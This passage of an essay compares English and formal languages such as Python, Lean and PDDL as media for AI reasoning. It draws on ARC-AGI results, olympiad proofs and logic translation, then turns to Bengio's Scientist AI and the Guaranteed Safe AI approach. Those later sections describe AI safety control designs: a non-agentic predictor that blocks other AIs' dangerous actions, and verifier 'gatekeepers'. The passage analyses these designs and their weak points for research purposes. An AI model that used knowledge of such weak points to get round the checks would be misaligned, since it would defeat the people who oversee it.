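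In 2025, Berman kept the procedure but replaced Python with English, and Claude with xAI's Grok-4. He switched to English because he found many ARC-AGI-2 rules too dependent on context to express in Python without long, fragile code. The system writes 30 instructions for a puzzle, revises the best five separately, and then writes five more that combine the best ideas. A computer can't run an English instruction, so another copy of Grok-4 applies each one to the examples, and the system counts how many grids or cells come out right. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports scores of 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

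The rise from 53.6% with Python to 79.6% with English is weak evidence that English works better, because the English result used Grok-4, which scores 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 by itself. Python closed 46% of the gap between Claude's own score and 100%, while English closed 39% of the same gap for Grok-4.

A better comparison is with Eric Pang's system, which he built at about the same time and which also used Grok-4 but wrote Python. The figures for Pang's system and for Grok-4 alone come from Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*.

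| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% |
| Grok-4 writing Python | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% |
| Grok-4 writing English | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% |

ARC-AGI-2's semi-private test set has 120 puzzles, so the English system's 3.4-point lead is about four puzzles. The English system also cost over three times as much on ARC-AGI-1. The two systems differed in more than their language, because Pang's built up a library of reusable functions, much as DreamCoder does. Both did much better than Grok-4 alone, which suggests that proposing many rules and testing them on the examples mattered more than the language of the rules. Pang's score is also evidence against Berman's view that Python is a poor fit for ARC-AGI-2.

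English programs seem to need a stronger model than Python programs. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis writes that English programs weren't possible with models weaker than Grok-4. This makes sense because a computer runs a Python function exactly, however weak the model that wrote it, whereas an English instruction is only as reliable as the model that follows it.

Writing and checking code can improve the performance of a model that already reasons in words. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a system from the company Poetiq has the model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code and corrects errors. Chollet and colleagues found that this system raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. But the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so some of the gain may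 come from the larger budget.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most tightly controlled of the ARC comparisons. The researchers trained one network to write a program that explains the examples, and another to predict the output grid directly. Both networks had the same architecture and learned from the same problems, yet they solved different kinds of puzzle. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for puzzles that depended on vaguer visual concepts.

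This fits the difficulty of defining concepts such as "cat" in a formal language. But the experiment doesn't test English, because the second network doesn't state a rule in any language.

The two methods performed about equally well overall. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using either method alone scored around 40%, and that all the top scores at the time came from systems that combined the two.

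### A DSL with 22 patterns

Das and colleagues tested a much smaller DSL than the one with 103 primitives. It has 22 patterns, such as filling enclosed areas, which they designed by hand after studying 100 training puzzles. Their system works as follows:

1. It finds the objects in each grid, mostly with ordinary software.
2. A language model suggests which of the 22 patterns could explain each example.
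3. The system keeps the patterns that recur across the examples.
4. Grok-4 receives these patterns as a hint and draws the answer.

The DSL system scored 24.4% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Das and colleagues also ran Berman's English-based system on the same puzzles, and it scored 26.6%. Both systems relied mainly on Grok-4. When Grok-4 chose two answers from the four that the systems proposed, the score was 30.8%. The DSL system solved some puzzles about enclosed areas and symmetry that the English system did not, while the English system solved others that required grouping the cells in a new way.

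With one attempt and no hints, Grok-4 scored 15.0%. Hints raised this to 20.5%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 24.4%. However, two other language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, helped produce the hints, so the DSL may not account for all of the improvement. The system rarely runs a complete DSL program. Grok-4 usually draws the final grid instead, so the experiment mainly tests the DSL as a vocabulary for hints and doesn't make full use of its exact semantics. Some failures occurred because a puzzle needed a pattern outside the 22, and others because Grok-4 didn't follow a useful hint.

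Programs can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program search that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, the search scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

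### ARC scores in late 2026

General-purpose models have since solved nearly all of both versions. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are at 94.2% and 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores don't measure how much of the models' reasoning was in words and how much was in code, but they leave little room for one language to outperform the other on ARC-AGI-2.

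Systems in the 2026 ARC Prize competition had to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before, and that four teams passed 85%. One strong entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), combined words and code. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices together rather than to any single one.

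The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% under the standard conditions. This gap of about 30 points for the same model is far larger than the gap between English and Python in the Grok-4 systems, so comparisons of languages are hard to trust unless everything around the model stays the same.

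*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already built rigorous abstractions. ARC doesn't fit this well, since its puzzles come without a formal language and models now solve nearly all of them. Chollet and colleagues' explanation fits better. They think AI can reliably take over a kind of task if the training data cover enough of the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check the answers. In ARC, a solver can check a rule against the puzzle's examples, whether the rule is written in natural or formal language.

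### Olympiad proofs in Lean and in English

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get six new problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems on AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software can check every step. AlphaProof solved three problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of the 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that people had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

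In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. It solved five of the six within the time limit and earned 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model scored the same. This time, human graders checked the proofs.

These results don't show that English is the better language for proofs, because the problems were different, the underlying models had improved for a year, and the newer systems had far less time. The 2025 problems allow a fairer comparison, because the company Harmonic also tried them with a system that writes proofs in Lean. According to *Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025), that system also solved five of the six.

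Harmonic's system also combines informal and formal reasoning. One part reasons informally, breaks a proof into smaller claims and translates them into Lean. Another part searches for formal proofs of those claims. English lets the system sketch a plan without filling in every detail, and Lean catches the mistakes in the plan.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding a proof and checking one are different tasks, and a language can help with one more than the other. For example, finding a factor to prove that 8,633 is not prime can take 24 trial divisions, one for each prime up to 89, but checking the proposed factorisation 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

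Lean can mechanically check proofs of any length, but it doesn't show which step to try next. A formal proof also has to include details that a mathematician would skip, which can make it harder to write. A few sentences of English can convey the idea of a proof, but a reader has to judge whether the idea works.

By late 2026, models were producing proofs faster than people could easily check them. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, provided the formal version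 states the same problem as the text.

### Handing the reasoning to a solver

Some systems use a language model only to translate and leave the reasoning to other software. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes one for logic. The language model translates each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "every", "some", "and" and "not". A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. The system repeats the translation several times and takes a majority vote on the answer.

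With GPT-4 as the translator, the system scored 26 percentage points higher on the ProofWriter test than GPT-4 did with a chain of thought. StarCoder+, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4's chain of thought by 10 points with the prover's help. On another test, FOLIO, the two methods did about equally well with GPT-4, probably because people wrote its problems, in sentences that are more varied and leave more unsaid. A computer generated the ProofWriter problems from simple rules, so their sentences are already close to logic.

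The prover doesn't draw invalid conclusions, so when it finishes in time, any wrong answer must come from the translation (or from the test's own answer key). Often the translation leaves out something too obvious to state. Suppose the premises are "Everyone who owns a dog walks every day" and "Rex is Mia's dog". A person would conclude that Mia walks every day, but a prover can't unless the translation also states that Mia owns Rex and that Rex is a dog. A chain of thought can fill such gaps without anyone noticing, but it can also contain invalid steps.

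Similarly, in *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a planning task, such as rearranging blocks, into the formal language PDDL. A conventional planner then searches for the shortest sequence of actions. The combined system found optimal plans for most problems, while the language model alone usually failed to find even a workable one. But people had already described the available actions, with their conditions and effects, in PDDL, which gave the combined system a good deal of help. The language model had to translate only the starting position and the goal.

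### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A translation can be flawless as a piece of logic and still mean something else. Take a world with three things: a patch of green grass, a red apple and a green apple. The sentence "Some grass is red" is false there. Its correct translation is

∃x (grass(x) ∧ red(x))

which means that there is something that is both grass and red. A translator might instead write

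∃x (grass(x) → red(x))

which means that there is something that is red if it is grass. Logic counts an if–then statement as true whenever its first part is false. Either apple therefore makes the second formula true, because apples aren't grass. The formula is well formed, and a prover will reason from it without any error. The mistake is easy to make, because the arrow is correct in the translation of "All grass is red".

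Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b + b = a. But in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5 instead of 3. If a translator declares a and b as natural numbers, the true statement becomes false. A translation can also make a hard problem trivial by including contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from these, so Lean will accept a very short proof unrelated to the original problem.

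*Planetarium* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors were common when GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL. GPT-4o followed the grammar in 96.1% of its translations and described a solvable problem in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. A planner would therefore have solved the wrong problem for about three quarters of the solvable translations. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so newer models probably do better.

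Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, they tested systems that had to read a problem in English, translate it into Lean and then prove it. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If both rates had held, the systems would have solved about 67% of the problems correctly (0.97 × 0.69), but the best result was about 36%. Much of the shortfall came from the test, because the English and formal versions differed for more than half of the problems. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected these discrepancies, the best result rose to 70%.

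Translating natural language into formal statements is difficult for people as well as language models. *ReForm* (2025) reports that human experts got the meaning wrong in up to 38.5% of cases.

Wrong translations are easier to catch in ARC than in mathematics. If a program for the blue outline runs without errors but fills the wrong cells, its output won't match the examples. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, and nothing checks whether that statement matches the English problem.

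One remedy is to give formal statements examples too. The world with one patch of grass and two apples is enough to reject the wrong formula for "Some grass is red", and the numbers 3 and 5 are enough to reject the faulty statement about subtraction. A system could try each translation on small cases like these before looking for a proof. A person or a language model would still have to decide what the English sentence implies in each case.

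## Natural-language statements as variables in Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's design for Scientist AI treats a whole English sentence as a variable that is either true or false. Leaving the sentence in English avoids mistranslating it into logic. The system is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own. Bengio hopes it can help with research and block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

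Language has a larger role in Scientist AI than in the consciousness prior. Sentences name Scientist AI's variables from the start, whereas in the consciousness prior a network found its own variables, and ordinary sentences were evidence of what good variables look like.

### Sentences as variables

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wanted a system that gives the probability of events. A language model instead gives the probability of wordings, so it might assign 0.3 to "The road is closed" as the next sentence of a text and 0.05 to "The road is shut". Neither number is the probability that the road is closed. The probabilities that statements are true can also be multiplied along an argument, since P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b given a).

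*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable for each valid statement in natural language, mathematics or code. The variable is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. A statement is valid if it describes something definite about the world. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" is not valid because it asserts nothing. "Red is the best color" is phrased as a fact but expresses a preference, so it isn't valid either. Adding context can make both valid, as in "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

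Statements combine through "not" and "and", which are enough to define "or" and "if" as well. A query consists of a condition x and a statement y, either of which can be a combination. A neural network called the Predictor answers with a number, Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is a dataset of n records and P₀ gives the probabilities before any data. P₀ covers a vast range of causal models and favours those with short descriptions. The 2025 paper gives the example that ten extra bits make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable in advance. It expects this to favour models made of many simple mechanisms that each involve few variables, much like the sparse factor graphs of the consciousness prior.

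Before training, software has to turn raw text into valid statements. It records a statement as a fact only if the statement is something like a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the software can record as a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The claim that the Earth is accelerating this way is a separate variable, which should get a very low probability. The 2026 paper sets requirements for this software but doesn't supply an algorithm.

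### A query with an intermediate statement

A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a query, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. If the query mentions somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these statements.

Take the village whose school often closes when the mountain road does, with this query:

- x: "The hotel's website stated on Monday that the mountain road was open."
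- y: "The village school was closed on Monday."

The Explainer proposes s, "The mountain road was open on Monday." Suppose the road is open on 70% of days, and that the hotel posts such a notice on 95% of the days when it is open and on 50% of the days when it is closed. Then

P(s | x) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If the school closes on 20% of days when the road is open and 90% of days when it is closed, and the notice itself has no effect on the school,

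P(y | x) ≈ 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

A system that simply believed the hotel would have answered 0.2.

The sum has two terms with one intermediate statement, but over a million with 20. The system therefore draws truth values for the intermediate statements at random and averages the resulting answers. In this example, 100 draws would usually give an average within about three percentage points of the exact answer.

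Now suppose the police stated on Monday that the road was closed, which they do on 90% of days when it is closed and 2% of days when it is open. If the police and the hotel decide independently what to announce, the probability that the road was open falls to 9%, and the probability that the school was closed rises to 84%. The two notices contradict each other, but the records of what each said are both true, and the variable s helps to explain both. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect that with enough data, variables about facts will be central to the best explanations, even though most of the data only record what people said.

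### How a statement gets its meaning

The data does not label most intermediate statements as true or false. The network could therefore learn to use s for something other than the state of the road, such as whether anyone said it was open.

Bengio and colleagues think the rest of the data will prevent this, through what they call semantic anchoring. The statement "The road was open" is connected to many others. It has paraphrases, such as "Drivers could cross the pass", and translations into other languages. It follows from "A lorry drove over the pass" and contradicts "The road was closed all day". It also helps explain measurements, such as a traffic counter's total of 412 vehicles. If s meant only that somebody had said the road was open, it wouldn't explain the traffic, so the network would need another variable for the actual state of the road, and its account of the data would be longer.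 The same words also occur in the claim and in reports of the claim, and representing them the same way in both keeps the account shorter. The intended meaning should therefore also be the one that compresses the data best.

The argument works well against meanings that conflict with much of the data, but less well against meanings that are wrong only in new combinations. Like the classifier that had seen only green lawns, the network might learn that "This is grass" means "This is a green plant with narrow leaves". The paraphrases, translations and measurements would all come from green lawns too, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. The ideal posterior's preference for short descriptions may help, because the definition is shorter without "green", but the network only approximates that posterior and has its own inductive bias.

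Bengio and colleagues require "semantic coverage", which means that the network doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify this. The network need not settle on one exact meaning, but any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty. For example, "The school was closed on Monday" could mean that the school was shut for the day or abolished. If these events have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.01, and the network gives the two readings weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its answer should be 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.30. The 2025 paper treats safety rules in a similar way. If an action would probably break a rule under any plausible reading, the system can block it.

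This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity that the network detects, but it doesn't help if the network misinterprets a word with no sign of uncertainty. The kernel learner's wrong prediction for the red square also came with no such sign.

### From compositional language to unseen queries

Even a small set of statements produces far more queries than anyone could train on. With 1,000 statements, there are about 166 billion ways to query one statement given three others, not counting negations. Scientist AI therefore depends on combinatorial generalisation, both for new combinations of statements and for new sentences.

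In their reply to one objection, Bengio and colleagues write that the system can understand queries absent from its training data. They give two reasons, that language is compositional and that the same language names the observed and the unobserved variables. For support they refer to their Proposition 4.16, but this proposition is about something else. It covers only observable statements whose truth one can deduce from the data, and it treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It states that with enough data and computation, the Predictor can approach the performance of the Bayesian posterior with unlimited data. The proof has two steps:

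1. The training objective reaches zero only if Q equals Pₙ on every query, so with enough computation Q approaches Pₙ.
2. As informative data accumulate, Pₙ approaches its limit.

Neither step uses the fact that statements consist of words. The proof would still work if each statement were just an arbitrary serial number and the network learned every answer separately, like Evans's speaker who memorised a hundred sentences. The compositional structure of language matters only before the limit, when training has covered a tiny share of the queries and the network has to generalise to the rest.

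The design does have an advantage over ordinary training here. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train the network partly on artificial examples generated from its own causal models. These can include situations that are rare in the real data, so the network could train on red grass even if the real data contained none. But the examples depend on the causal models being right. If those models treat greenness as part of what "grass" means, more training will reinforce the mistake.

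The claim about unseen queries depends on Assumption 4.11, that with enough data and computation the Predictor will have semantic coverage for the statements that matter. The 2026 paper argues for this assumption but doesn't prove it. Its reasons are that existing language models understand language well, that semantic anchoring fixes meanings, and that compositionality extends those meanings to new statements insofar as the network has learned the constraints and respects them. That last condition is hard to meet, because a compositional language makes it possible to work out new combinations but doesn't ensure that a network will do so. SCAN's commands are perfectly compositional, yet networks trained on them in the ordinary way failed on almost every new command with "jump".

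The success of language models is better evidence, since they handle an enormous range of new sentences. But Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from a language model, because a model that has learned to imitate people might also have learned human-like goals. They argue that nothing would be lost, because a Predictor that gave accurate probabilities for statements such as "The next word in the hotel's notice is 'open'" could do whatever a language model does. This doesn't show that training would produce an accurate Predictor, and they say they haven't tested whether current training methods would.

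They describe Assumption 4.11 as a modelling and engineering premise that needs testing. The assumption seems plausible for everyday statements but less certain for unprecedented situations, which a system meant to block dangerous actions would also have to judge.

### The proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to test their assumptions about meaning:

- Ask about "The road was open" and "Somebody said that the road was open", and check that the network treats them differently.
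- Rephrase or translate a statement and see whether its probability changes.
- Check that the answers respect contradictions and entailments.
- Ask factual questions in fields where the training data mostly report what people said.
- Read the statements that the Explainer proposes.

The test with factual questions comes closest to testing systematicity. Suppose a network has seen "The king was ill" only inside reports such as "The chronicle stated that the king was ill", and has seen plain facts mainly in measurements and proofs. To judge "The king was ill" as a fact, it has to handle familiar content in a new role, much as networks tested on COGS had to handle "hedgehog" as an object. The Explainer gives the network some training in this, because it must propose the claim itself whenever a record reports it, but no record in the data confirms the answer.

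Consistency is easier to test than meaning. A network that treats grass as necessarily green will pass the translation test if it makes the same mistake in French. To detect the mistake, a tester would have to remove red grass from the training data and then ask the network what follows if a lawn is red.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves these tests to future work. It mentions a first step that needs fewer resources: further training an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

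### World models in a formal language

Two years earlier, Bengio co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that relies much more on formal languages. It describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

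They grade world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
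| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |

They placed an earlier version of Bengio's approach at level 2, or level 4 if the model passed additional checks. That version used natural language to make the theories readable. The system would favour theories it could convert into natural language and back with little error. This can catch a theory that people couldn't read, although errors in the two conversions might cancel out.

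A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, like the one for the tug-of-war tournament. But some concepts are hard to define in any formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws.

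Dalrymple launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop this approach. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, describes a common modelling language with exact semantics. People and AI agents could use it to combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations, electronic circuits and random processes. The language would include operators for joining models and a library of results about the combined models. For example, if a pump and its power supply each came with a guarantee, such a result might show whether the guarantees still hold when the two are connected. New combinations would then have a definite meaning by construction, as they do in the small language for lists.

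The programme originally set out to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Formal methods suit cybersecurity because computer programs already have an exact semantics. The programme also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

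### English sentences or exact definitions

Scientist AI could consider a far wider range of questions than a formal world model, because it would have a variable for every valid statement that people can write, including "The medicine harmed the patient". A formal world model covers only what somebody has defined. ARIA's language would make definitions easier to write and join, but it would not supply a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a logical specification could use neural networks for such concepts, but the meaning of "harm" would then depend on training, as the meaning of "grass" does with its classifier.

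A formal expression is unambiguous, but translating an English rule into one requires choosing a reading first. GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were usually valid but described the wrong problem. Scientist AI can keep several readings and weigh them. It can still make translation errors, because its software has to classify each sentence as stating a fact or reporting a claim. When the classification is uncertain, the software records a claim, which makes it less likely to record a falsehood as a fact.

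The formal approach is much easier to check. A verifier can prove that a property holds in infinitely many situations, including combinations nobody has thought of, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model could be wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. The formula is the same as for errors in a long chain of thought. With Scientist AI, a tester can look for incoherent answers, such as a higher probability for "The road was open and the school was closed" than for "The road was open". The ideal posterior is always coherent, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network won't match it exactly. Testing can't prove that there are no contradictions among billions of untested queries.

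The two approaches also require different work. For a formal model, people have to write or inspect the definitions and assumptions, which Ammann expects to become the main human task as AI takes over the proofs. Scientist AI doesn't need people to define each concept, but it requires converting a huge amount of text into statements, training a large network from scratch, and drawing many samples for each difficult query.

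The two approaches can be combined, because Scientist AI also accepts mathematics and code as valid statements. It uses English for whatever nobody has defined exactly. For example, an engineer could prove from a formal model that a bridge can carry a certain load and add the result to the data as a fact. The system could then use that fact to answer an English question about whether the road will stay open. In the 2026 paper, the causal models are also programs, because they have too many variables to list.

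*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a different combination, in which an agent would learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version of it for a verifier to work on. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error such a simplification introduces. But if they measure the error only in situations like those the agent has already met, it may be larger in new combinations.
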